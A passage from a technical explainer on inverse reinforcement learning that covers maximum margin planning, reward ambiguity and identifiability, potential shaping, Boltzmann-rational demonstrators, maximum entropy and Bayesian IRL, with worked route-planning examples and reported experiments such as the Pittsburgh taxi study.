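| 2 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 3.7 | Shortcut |
| 4 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | Shortcut |
| 6 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 6.4 | Road |

After three steps the robot would already take the road on the real map, but training continues until it would also take the road on the altered map. The last step raises the cost above 2.67, and the shrinking then brings it back down.

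The objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a merely local optimum. Ratliff and colleagues prove that with a small constant step size, the error in the weights shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step until they are within a certain distance of the best ones. If the steps get smaller over time, the weights converge to the best ones, though more slowly.

They also prove a result for a robot that learns on the job. The robot plans a route, sees what the teacher would have done, adjusts its weights and moves on to the next task. If some fixed weights w* meet every margin, the robot's total loss over n tasks grows no faster than

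‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)),

up to a constant factor. The average loss per task therefore falls towards zero. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 reduces the limit on it about sevenfold. The size of the map doesn't appear in the formula, and this depends on having a margin that grows with the loss. If the method treated all wrong routes alike, they say, the guarantee would be much weaker and would get worse on larger maps.

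Weights that meet every margin may not exist. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, allow for this by adding the total slack of the best fixed weights to the limit. The average loss may therefore never reach zero if no costs can explain the teacher's routes. They also bound the expected loss on new tasks from the same source as the training examples. All these results are about the objective or the robot's routes, and none shows that the weights match the teacher's preferences.

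### Routes that no costs can explain

Suppose the teacher makes the same crossing three times, twice by road and once over the grass. No costs can meet all three margins. With grass at 2.67, the two road examples need no slack and the grass example needs 8. Lowering grass to 1 would reduce the slack on the grass example to 3 but raise it to 5 on each of the others, for a total of 13. The method therefore keeps grass at 2.67 and accepts that it can't explain the odd route. (In their 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues squared the slack, which gives large misses more weight and would pull the cost of grass down.)

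*Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents slack as an advantage over apprenticeship learning when the expert is suboptimal. Slack can let the margin calculation return informative weights where it might otherwise return only zeros, as it would for the three-lane driver. But we can't tell from a slack of 8 whether the teacher made a mistake, was in a hurry, or could see that the grass was dry that day. Slack can also be positive when the robot copies the teacher perfectly. With grass at 2, the robot takes the road as the teacher did, but the road examples still miss their margin by 2.

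Silver and colleagues used slack to find suspicious examples. They fitted costs to a single drive, looked for moments with unusually high slack, and removed those moments from the training data. They list four possible causes:

- different experts disagree;
- the expert makes a mistake;
- the expert and the robot perceive the ground differently;
- the expert does something other than what they had planned.

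The last of the four causes can occur when a driver enters a cul-de-sac before being able to see that it is one, and has to turn back. The recording then looks as if the driver chose the detour from the start. Only one of the four causes is an error of judgement by the teacher, and Silver and colleagues accept that a discarded example may have been correct and the robot's perception or planner at fault.

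A bad example can also do harm even when training allows slack. People often steer further around an obstacle than they need to. If the ground is the same everywhere, the longer route has a higher total cost than the shorter one unless the ground's cost is zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the cost of that ground, which can spoil the fit to other examples. In one illustration, a wide detour across grass lowered the cost of grass so much that the planner could no longer reproduce a second route. Silver and colleagues prevented this by giving equal total weight to the costs to be raised and the costs to be lowered. This raised the cost of grass by about 12%, and the planner reproduced the second route again.

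### Following the road and hiding in the trees

Ratliff and colleagues first tested whether different example routes over the same terrain could produce different behaviour. They sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes and added blurred versions, so that each cell also carried information about its surroundings. The teacher drew one route that followed the road and another that kept to the trees. After training on just one of these routes, the planner showed the same preference in a part of the image it hadn't seen. The features were the same both times, so the difference came from the teacher's route. The results are pictures of individual routes, so they don't show how reliably the method works.

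A second experiment used laser-range data collected by helicopter. The features included elevation, how strongly the ground reflected the laser, colour and local shape. On ground not used in training, the planned routes often matched the teacher's closely. When they didn't, they still avoided buildings and tended to follow roads rather than grass.

Ratliff and colleagues also tried two alternatives on this terrain. One was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step from the features of the current cell and the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would have a 4% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right. A planner doesn't have this problem, because it compares complete routes to the goal.

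The other alternative was to teach the costs directly. A trainer marked regions as low, medium or high cost and adjusted the labels after seeing the results. The hand-labelled maps looked reasonable, but the planner did significantly worse with them. Route choice depends on exact ratios between costs, which are difficult to judge by eye. The comparison scored routes by their loss, which maximum margin planning is designed to reduce, so it somewhat favours that method. But the trainer also had advantages, since they knew how the planner worked and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning had produced.

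### Agnostic about the teacher's reward

Ratliff and colleagues assume only that the goal is to mimic behaviour. Their method is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function", so they don't claim to have found out what the teacher wants. Feature matching, they say, relies on two strong assumptions, that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally in the MDP and that the learner can nearly match the feature totals. They compare their own method to discriminative learning, which learns to give the right answer without modelling how the data arose. Low costs for trees make the robot hide, regardless of whether the teacher wanted concealment, liked shade or was following instructions.

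The learned costs also depend on the planner and on the units used to measure features, which have nothing to do with the teacher. Some planners average the cost of nearby cells to allow for the width of the vehicle. Silver and colleagues adjust the training so that the planner reproduces the teacher's route after this averaging, so the same route can produce different costs with a different planner. *Learning to Search* explains that a feature with ten times the range of another will probably dominate the result, because a tiny weight on it has as much effect as a large weight on the other. Measuring slope in different units could therefore change the robot's behaviour even if the teacher's preferences stayed the same.

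If the driver really was choosing the lowest-cost route, the route shows that a cell of grass costs at least 1.67 times as much as a cell of road. Any more precise ratio comes from the loss, the preference for small weights or the planner. This is reasonable for a robot that has to cross a field, but it makes the weights poor evidence of what the driver values.

### Learning new features

A weighted sum of features is sometimes too simple to produce the right costs. If the only feature is brightness, for example, it can give the lowest cost to dark ground or to bright ground, but not to mid-grey roads. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues ran into this problem in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* with a greyscale satellite image and blurred copies of it. The best cost map the original method could find was almost uniform, so the planner drove nearly straight to the goal.

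Their solution, MMPBoost, lets the program build new features. The program trains as before and finds the cheapest route on the loss-augmented map. If this route differs from the teacher's, the program trains a classifier to tell the cells on the two routes apart. It then applies the classifier to every cell on every map, adds the output as a new feature, and repeats. On the greyscale image, the first feature it built was largely a road detector, although nobody had labelled any roads. MMPBoost also did better than the original method did with features that people had designed for this imagery. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises MMPBoost because its classifiers are based on only two routes at a time and don't account for the effect of a new feature across the whole map.

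Ratliff and colleagues also took 301 examples from several kilometres of driving by an experienced operator. After a few rounds, MMPBoost had a lower average loss than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. In one case, the engineered system would have left a narrow path and cut through dense woods, while the learned costs kept the robot on the path, as the operator had. They appear to have measured the loss on the training examples, so the result is weak evidence about new terrain.

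A later version, LEARCH, was simpler and tested much more widely. It learns the logarithm of the cost, which keeps all costs positive and allows much larger differences between them. On routes drawn by someone who hadn't helped develop the cost maps, LEARCH's average loss was 0.551, compared with 0.675 for an engineered map. Crusher used LEARCH maps for more than 600 kilometres of monitored driving. Ratliff and colleagues also compared learned and engineered maps on two courses, scoring each run by the costs that Crusher's own sensors recorded.

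| Course | Map | Distance (km) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Engineered | 6.49 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Engineered | 5.81 | 21,220 | 517.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but over ground that scored better. The scores came from a system that engineers had tuned by hand, so they measure agreement with those engineers' judgement of risk.

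Researchers later shifted from maximum margin planning towards methods that model people's choices as partly random. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes maximum margin planning as scaling well, because training needs only a fast planner, but as less robust to noise in real data. In a test on drivers' trips, maximum margin planning with linear costs predicted the exact route 42.4% of the time, compared with 42.7% for a hand-designed formula based on travel time and penalties, and 45.2% for maximum entropy IRL, which allows for random variation. With a richer reward function, the gap between the two learning methods narrowed, with maximum margin planning at 48.5% and maximum entropy IRL at 49.2%.

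## How many different rewards explain the same behaviour?

The teacher who kept to the road showed only that the cost of a grass cell is at least 1.67 times that of a road cell. Many rewards would still fit even if the demonstrator always took the best action and the learner knew the entire policy instead of a few recordings. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal.

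### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell assume that the reward depends only on the state. They label the actions so that a₁ is whatever the demonstrator does in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of every state. P_a1 is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's action, P_a is the same table for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R is the value of each state if the demonstrator keeps following the same policy. The demonstrator's action must lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. The derivation in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the present state's reward cancels out of the comparison because the demonstrator collects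 it whatever they do next.

On the motorway with one slow lorry, let L, F and C be the rewards for being behind the lorry, in the fast lane and on the clear road, and suppose the driver has nothing left to decide after reaching the clear road. With γ = 0.9, overtaking is optimal when

C ≥ F and 0.1F + 0.9C ≥ L.

The driver's own rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 pass both tests. So do 0.8, 0 and 0.9, which describe someone who gets nothing from the fast lane and is almost as happy behind the lorry as on the clear road. Setting all three rewards to zero also works, as it does for any policy in any MDP, because the left-hand side of Ng and Russell's condition is then zero. Any behaviour is consistent with zero rewards because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. More recordings of the same drive would not narrow down the rewards, since the learner already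 knows the whole policy.

### Breaking the tie

Ng and Russell added two preferences to pick one reward from the many that explain the behaviour. They favour rewards that make the demonstrator's action much better than the next-best one, adding up the gaps over all states. They also favour small rewards, by subtracting λ times the total size of the rewards from the score. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty tends to leave only a few states with a nonzero reward. The designer also has to cap the rewards (Brown University slides, 2024), for the same reason that maximum margin planning has to keep its weights small. A linear program can then quickly find the reward with the highest score.

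If rewards on the motorway must lie between −1 and 1, the total gap is 1.9C − 0.9F − L, and the answer depends on λ.

| λ | Behind the lorry | Fast lane | Clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in all four rows explain the overtaking. This driver would also pull out from behind the endless column of lorries, but only the reward in the second row gives a learner any reason to do the same. Under the other three, the fast lane is worth no more than following a lorry.

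The driver's behaviour gives no evidence about which λ to choose, and overtaking does not show that the gap between overtaking and staying put is as large as possible. Ng and Russell call these preferences "natural heuristics". According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), critics objected as early as 2010 that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount. A preference for few rewards can count as evidence if the designer has independent grounds for it, for example in a maze with a single exit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidates by assuming that the reward is sparse or has some other simple structure. It is hard to see what would justify the same assumption about everything a person cares about.

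### Differences that change nothing

Some of the candidates differ only in scale, which doesn't matter on its own. Adding the same constant to every state is also harmless in a task that never ends, but it can change the best route on a map where the robot stops at its goal. If each road cell carries a penalty of 1 and each grass cell a penalty of 2, the teacher's six-cell route totals 6 and the four-cell shortcut totals 7. Adding 2 to every cell raises the totals to 18 and 15, which makes the shortcut the better route.

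The scale of an inferred reward matters when the learner combines it with another reward. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh split a person's reward into a lasting part, which the learner has to discover, and a known part for the task. A car may earn a task reward for parallel parking, while its owner also cares about not boxing in the neighbours. Doubling the owner's part would make the neighbours count twice as much relative to parking. In this setting, two lasting rewards lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant. They call any ambiguity that remains "merely representational". In a 2016 paper, Amin and Singh contrasted this with experimental unidentifiability, where behaviour in another environment would reveal the difference between two rewards, but the learner hasn't seen the demonstrator act there.

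*Potential shaping* can make a reward look completely different without changing any decision. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

After discounting, the bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later. Over a whole run, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities. For example, the fast lane could have a potential of −5 and the other two states a potential of 0.

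| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pull out | 0.3 | −4.2 |
| Stay in the fast lane | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Pull back in | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Continue on the clear road | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Overtaking is worth 8.13 and staying put is worth 3 under both rewards. But someone who read the shaped column as a description of the driver would conclude that the driver strongly dislikes pulling out and greatly enjoys pulling back in.

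A reward can also vary freely wherever the demonstrator never goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a common model in which the demonstrator acts partly at random, shaping and changes of this sort are the only ones that do not affect behaviour in a fixed environment. If none of the teacher's maps contained a marsh, the reward for crossing marsh could take any value, and this does no harm until the robot comes to one. Ground that the teacher could have crossed but avoided gives some information. If the teacher's route avoids grass, the reward for crossing grass must be below a certain level, but it could be any amount lower.

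### One cell of grass or five of road

Suppose a new map offers a choice between one cell of grass and five cells of road. A robot that sets the cost of grass at 2.67, as maximum margin planning did, will cross the grass, while one that sets it at 10 will take the road. Both costs explain the teacher's original route perfectly, so more demonstrations of that route would not help the robot choose between them.

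Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the candidates and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much loss a wrong choice could cause. They propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss, over all the candidates, is smallest. On this map, suppose the designer is sure that grass costs no more than 10. The road costs 5, so crossing the grass loses at most 5, which happens if grass costs 10. Taking the road loses at most 3.33, which happens if grass costs 1.67. The robot should therefore take the road.

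If the upper limit were 8 instead of 10, crossing would lose at most 3, and the robot should cross. So the decision still depends on a number that the teacher never supplied. The advantage is that the designer can see how large the loss could be. Lazzati and Metelli use the smallest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the demonstrations are for a particular purpose. If that loss is too large, the designer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

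### When actions have new consequences

The shaped rewards for the motorway were harmless because the potentials cancelled. Whether they still cancel depends on how the learner stores the rewards. Many learners keep one number for each state and action, so the learner in this example would record −4.2 for trying to pull out.

Now suppose the fast lane is busy and only one attempt in four succeeds, while a failed attempt leaves the car behind the lorry. Under the driver's own rewards, trying until a gap appears is worth 6.95 and staying put is worth 3, so the driver should keep trying. The learner loses 4.2 on every attempt, including the failures, and gains the compensating 5.6 only after it has got out. Under its rewards, trying is worth −3.44, so it stays behind the lorry for ever.

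If the learner had kept a separate reward for each outcome, a failed attempt would have earned 0.3 and the potentials would still have cancelled. But every attempt on the old road succeeded, so the demonstrations don't show what a failed attempt is worth.

Skalse and Abate give a more extreme example. A learner watches a demonstrator on a slippery grid, where steering right moves the demonstrator straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for any move that goes right and −1 for any move that goes left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the two right diagonals, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both rewards, steering right earns an average of 1 and steering up or down earns an average of 0, so the demonstrator behaves identically. On firm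 ground, where there are no diagonal slips, a learner maximising the second reward goes left, because moving straight left gives 1 and moving straight right gives −1.

### What different demonstrators reveal

Skalse and Abate worked out how much ambiguity remains under each of the three common behavioural models. An optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best but not by how much. The learner can assign any value to each state, then adjust the rewards so that the demonstrator's actions achieve those values and all other actions achieve less.

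The other two models allow for some randomness. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes every action sometimes, but takes better ones exponentially more often. A *maximum-causal-entropy* demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. In both models, the frequency of each action gives evidence of how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. Someone who crosses the grass on one trip in ten probably minds it less than someone who crosses it on one trip in a thousand. Skalse and Abate prove that, under either model, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same, as on the slippery grid.

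| Demonstrator | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What the learner can work out in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any that keep the same actions best | The best policies, but rarely how the others rank |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank |
| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank |

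The ranking of the other policies matters when the best one is unavailable. If a flood closed the teacher's road and left only a detour of 12 road cells, a robot with grass at 2.67 would take the shortcut, at a cost of about 9, and a robot with grass at 10 would take the detour. The first row of the table slightly overstates what the learner can identify. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the same one, the learner can't identify even the full set of best policies.

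Skalse and Abate study how badly a reward can transfer under these models by measuring the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's in even a single state, the candidate rewards include two that are at a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, as long as the demonstrator's actions have some effect on what happens next.

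A tiny change in the environment can cause the largest possible error, but this theorem covers the worst case and allows every combination of state, action and next state to have its own reward. A learner that builds its reward from a short list of features couldn't represent the stranger of the two rewards on the slippery grid. In the road-and-grass example, only one number is unknown, and the robot goes wrong only on maps where that number matters. So features protect against much of this ambiguity, as long as the list is complete.

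### Seeing the demonstrator somewhere else

A single drive on the new map would show whether grass costs the teacher more or less than five cells of road. The designer could then keep choosing maps that halve the remaining range. If the cost lies between 1.67 and 10, eight well-chosen maps would narrow the range to about 0.03.

Amin and colleagues use the same idea for a reward with any number of states. Their learner puts the person in an artificial task where, from each state, they can stay for ever or move to a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known reward to each state and watches whether the person leaves. If they do, their own reward plus the added one must be zero or less. Each demonstration tests all the states at once, so the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and doesn't depend on the number of states. If rewards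 lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01. Amin and Singh (2016) get a similar result by changing the environment without adding rewards.

Few learners can choose a person's tasks like this. Amin and colleagues therefore also let the tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one, and count a mistake whenever the learner's plan is worse than the person's by more than ε. The learner keeps a region of possible weights and acts on the weights at its centre. The demonstration that follows each mistake rules out about half the region. With d features, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks there are. For 15 features and an ε of 0.1, the bound in their proof comes to about 2,400 mistakes. They also prove that any algorithm must make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. The learner may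 never find the true reward in this setting, but it doesn't always need to. If the same task keeps coming up, for example, it can copy the first demonstration.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), ask how much a learner can gain from just one more environment. Their demonstrator is of the maximum-causal-entropy kind, and they show that every reward consistent with a policy π has the form

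f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

Here λ is the weight on varied behaviour (not Ng and Russell's penalty), T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over the possible next states, and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward function, under which v(s) is the value of being in state s. The motorway has three states and two actions, so there are six reward values to find. The two action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so watching the driver gives only three independent numbers, which leaves three reward values free. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on the differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all their values by the same amount doesn't change it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part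 II* (2026) describes two conventions for choosing v, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Like Ng and Russell's tie-breakers, these conventions select a reward function without adding evidence for it.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their behaviour together usually determines the reward up to a constant. The motorway example shows why, even though its drivers never act at random. An impatient driver with the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 would still overtake, because overtaking would be worth 1.05 and staying put 0.6. Under the shaped rewards, the same driver would stay put, because overtaking would be worth −0.95. Seeing the impatient driver overtake therefore rules out the shaped rewards.

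But the two demonstrators must want exactly the same things, and people who differ in patience probably differ in other ways too. If they want different things, there may be no single reward that explains both people's behaviour. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the two environments are too alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward.

### Which environments to choose

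The environment the demonstrations come from also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments, where a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. Even unlimited feedback in the second, less informative environment wouldn't fix this.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the expert from a fixed set of environments. The learner first watches the expert in every environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would teach it most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for acting well somewhere in the set. They prove that, after this warm-up, the reward lost in the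 worst environment of the set falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

They tested this on sets of 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls and three goals of unknown worth. A version that skipped the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same. It is less clear what a person would do in a maze with no reachable goal, or what a learner should conclude from it.

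In another experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten randomly generated environments, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one kind of set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other kind mixed very similar environments with outliers. The figures are the worst-case loss of reward, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
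|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments (no warm-up) | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the learner had seen the expert in only one environment, learning a reward transferred worse than copying the expert. Abbeel and Ng's argument for learning rewards held up in this test only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments. Choosing those environments carefully made a large difference when some were more distinct than others, but little difference when all were about equally distinct.

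No selection rule can remove some of the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues show that if no environment in the set reveals a particular part of the reward, the resulting error stays the same however many demonstrations the learner collects, and someone would have to add a new environment to reduce it. For their guarantees, they also assume that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. When that assumption is wrong, the bound on the loss gains an extra term that grows with how far the expert falls short of the model.

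## What if the demonstrator makes random mistakes?

People who know what they want still sometimes miss a turning. A learner that assumes the demonstrator always takes the best action has to treat that mistake as evidence about the reward. If the same person chooses differently on two identical trips, the only rewards that fit both trips are those that make the two choices equally good. Two methods from 2007 and 2008 instead make a weaker assumption, that people choose better actions more often than worse ones.

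### How often people choose the better action

Under Boltzmann rationality, the usual version of this assumption, the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose completely at random, and as β grows, their chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

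For the driver behind the slow lorry, pulling out now is worth 8.13, and waiting one step before pulling out is worth 7.62. The driver pulls out now 63% of the time with β = 1 and 89% of the time with β = 4. Waiting is a common mistake because it is worth only 0.51 less. With β = 1 and two options, a person should choose an option worth 10 less than the other only about once in 22,000 choices. People probably press the wrong button more often than that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a variant in which the person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, regardless of what the options are worth.

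Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the idea that people settle for good enough. Suppose we know only that someone accepts a certain average shortfall from the best option. The Boltzmann distribution describes their choices with the fewest additional assumptions, and β falls as the accepted shortfall grows. For two options that differ in value by 2, an average shortfall of 0.24 corresponds to β = 1.

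A learner needs β to infer from the formula how strongly a person prefers one option. If someone picks the better of two options 88% of the time, then β multiplied by the gap in value is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The gap is therefore about 2 if β is 1, and about 1 if β is 2. A careless person with a strong preference can behave exactly like a careful person with a weak one, and more choices of the same kind won't distinguish them. According to the survey, estimating β requires a calibration reward, which means watching the person choose between things whose value to them is already known.

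### The least committed explanation

When the teacher made the same crossing twice by road and once over the grass, maximum margin planning treated the grass trip as slack. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses all three trips. It assigns each route a probability so that the average feature totals under those probabilities equal the teacher's. The teacher averaged one cell of grass per trip and the grass shortcut has three, so the shortcut must have a probability of one third.

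On most maps, many sets of probabilities would match. Suppose there were a second shortcut with the same numbers of road and grass cells. The totals would then fix only the combined probability of the two shortcuts. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most evenly spread distribution that fits the data. It gives each shortcut a probability of one sixth, because nothing the teacher did favours either. The resulting distribution always has the form

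P(route) = e^(−w · f(route)) / Z,

where w · f is the cost of the route and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and cheaper ones are exponentially likelier. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights.

To find the weights, the program compares the teacher's average feature totals with the model's expected totals. If the model's total for grass is higher, the program raises the cost of grass. The two earlier methods used the same kind of difference, but they compared the teacher with a single planned route or a mixture of policies instead of an average over all routes. Suppose the map has one shortcut and both kinds of ground cost 1, so the shortcut costs 4 and the road 6. The model gives the shortcut a probability of 88%, for an expected total of 2.64 cells of grass per trip, while the teacher averaged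 1. The program keeps the cost of road at 1 and raises the cost of grass until the expected total is also 1, which happens when grass costs 1.90.

This answer depends on β, because the cost of road is fixed. If β were 0.1, the same three trips would give grass a cost of 3.98. On the map with a choice between three cells of grass and seven of road, a robot using that cost would stay on the road, while a robot using the original answer would cross the grass.

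Matching feature totals gives the same guarantee as apprenticeship learning. It also gives useful weights for the driver who spent 60% of the journey in the fast lane, 30% in the middle lane and 10% in the slow lane. That behaviour was optimal only for a reward of zero. If the driver can choose any lane at each step, the maximum entropy weights for the three lanes are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The model treats the time outside the fast lane as error, although the driver may have liked variety.

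The formula can give different probabilities when applied to routes instead of single actions. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths between two places, where the first junction leads either to one of them or to a road that later splits into the other two. A model of single actions gives the first path a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, and these numbers can change on the return trip. Their model, which compares whole routes, gives each path a third. But it also treats two near-identical shortcuts as twice as tempting as one, which is doubtful. If the teacher still crossed the grass on one trip in three, adding the second shortcut to the map would raise the inferred cost of grass from 1.90 to 2.13.

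The method also needs a correction when actions have random outcomes. Spreading probability evenly over whole paths favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, because chance also spreads out the paths (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, counts only the randomness in the person's own choices, given what they know at the time.

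### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, which counted its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by type. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. They gave each method the start and end of a trip and had it predict the route.

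| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model of single actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, though it still got nearly half the trips substantially wrong. It used one set of weights for all 25 drivers, and its features included neither traffic nor the time of day, so some of what the model treated as noise was probably good judgement by the drivers.

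The study was the largest of its kind in 2008. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* later extended the approach to hundreds of millions of road segments and recorded trips, and improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide. Models of noisy choice require a lot of computation at that scale, so the paper's method has an adjustable planning horizon that trades some of those models' robustness for the speed of an ordinary route planner.

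### A probability for every reward

Maximum entropy IRL still returns a single set of reward weights. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps every candidate reward and gives each a probability. The method starts with a *prior*, the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability that the Boltzmann formula assigns to the observed actions under that reward.

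Suppose a cell of grass costs 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely at first, and β is 1. After the teacher's three crossings, the probabilities are 7%, 83% and 10%. The learner can then plan a route on a new map using the average cost of grass, which is 2.03. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the average reward gives the smallest expected loss. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over all the candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward. Planning with the average is more optimistic than guarding against the worst candidate, and it relies on the probabilities being right.

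Setting β too high can lead the learner badly wrong. If the teacher crosses the grass once, a learner with β = 1 still assigns a 25% probability to grass costing 2 or 3. With β = 5, that probability falls below 1%, so a single slip nearly rules out what may be the true cost. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that learning it from data improves the inferred reward.

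The prior makes explicit the preferences among rewards that other methods build into tie-breaking rules. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's linear program, which favours small rewards, finds the most probable reward under one particular prior, if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. A designer who knows more can choose a better prior. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used one in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, since a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

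In random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL came closer than Ng and Russell's method to the true reward and chose better policies. The demonstrators were programs that had stopped learning early or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The main drawback of the Bayesian method is the computation needed to sample many possible rewards. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet made Bayesian IRL work beyond relatively simple environments.

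### Doing better than the teacher

If mistakes really are random, a learner can do better than its teacher by not copying them. A learner that samples routes from the maximum entropy model would cross the grass on one trip in three, as the teacher does. If it plans with the learned costs instead, it takes the road every time, because the road costs 6 and the shortcut over the grass costs 6.69.

A learner can also outperform its demonstrator without a reward function. *Transcendence* (2024) proves this for a model trained on an expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes answers at random, provided the model favours its most probable answers strongly enough. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls the same approach with several experts a "wisdom of the crowd" and requires their errors to be uncorrelated. If most demonstrations contain the same mistake, the most common action is wrong,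 and the learner needs another source of information.
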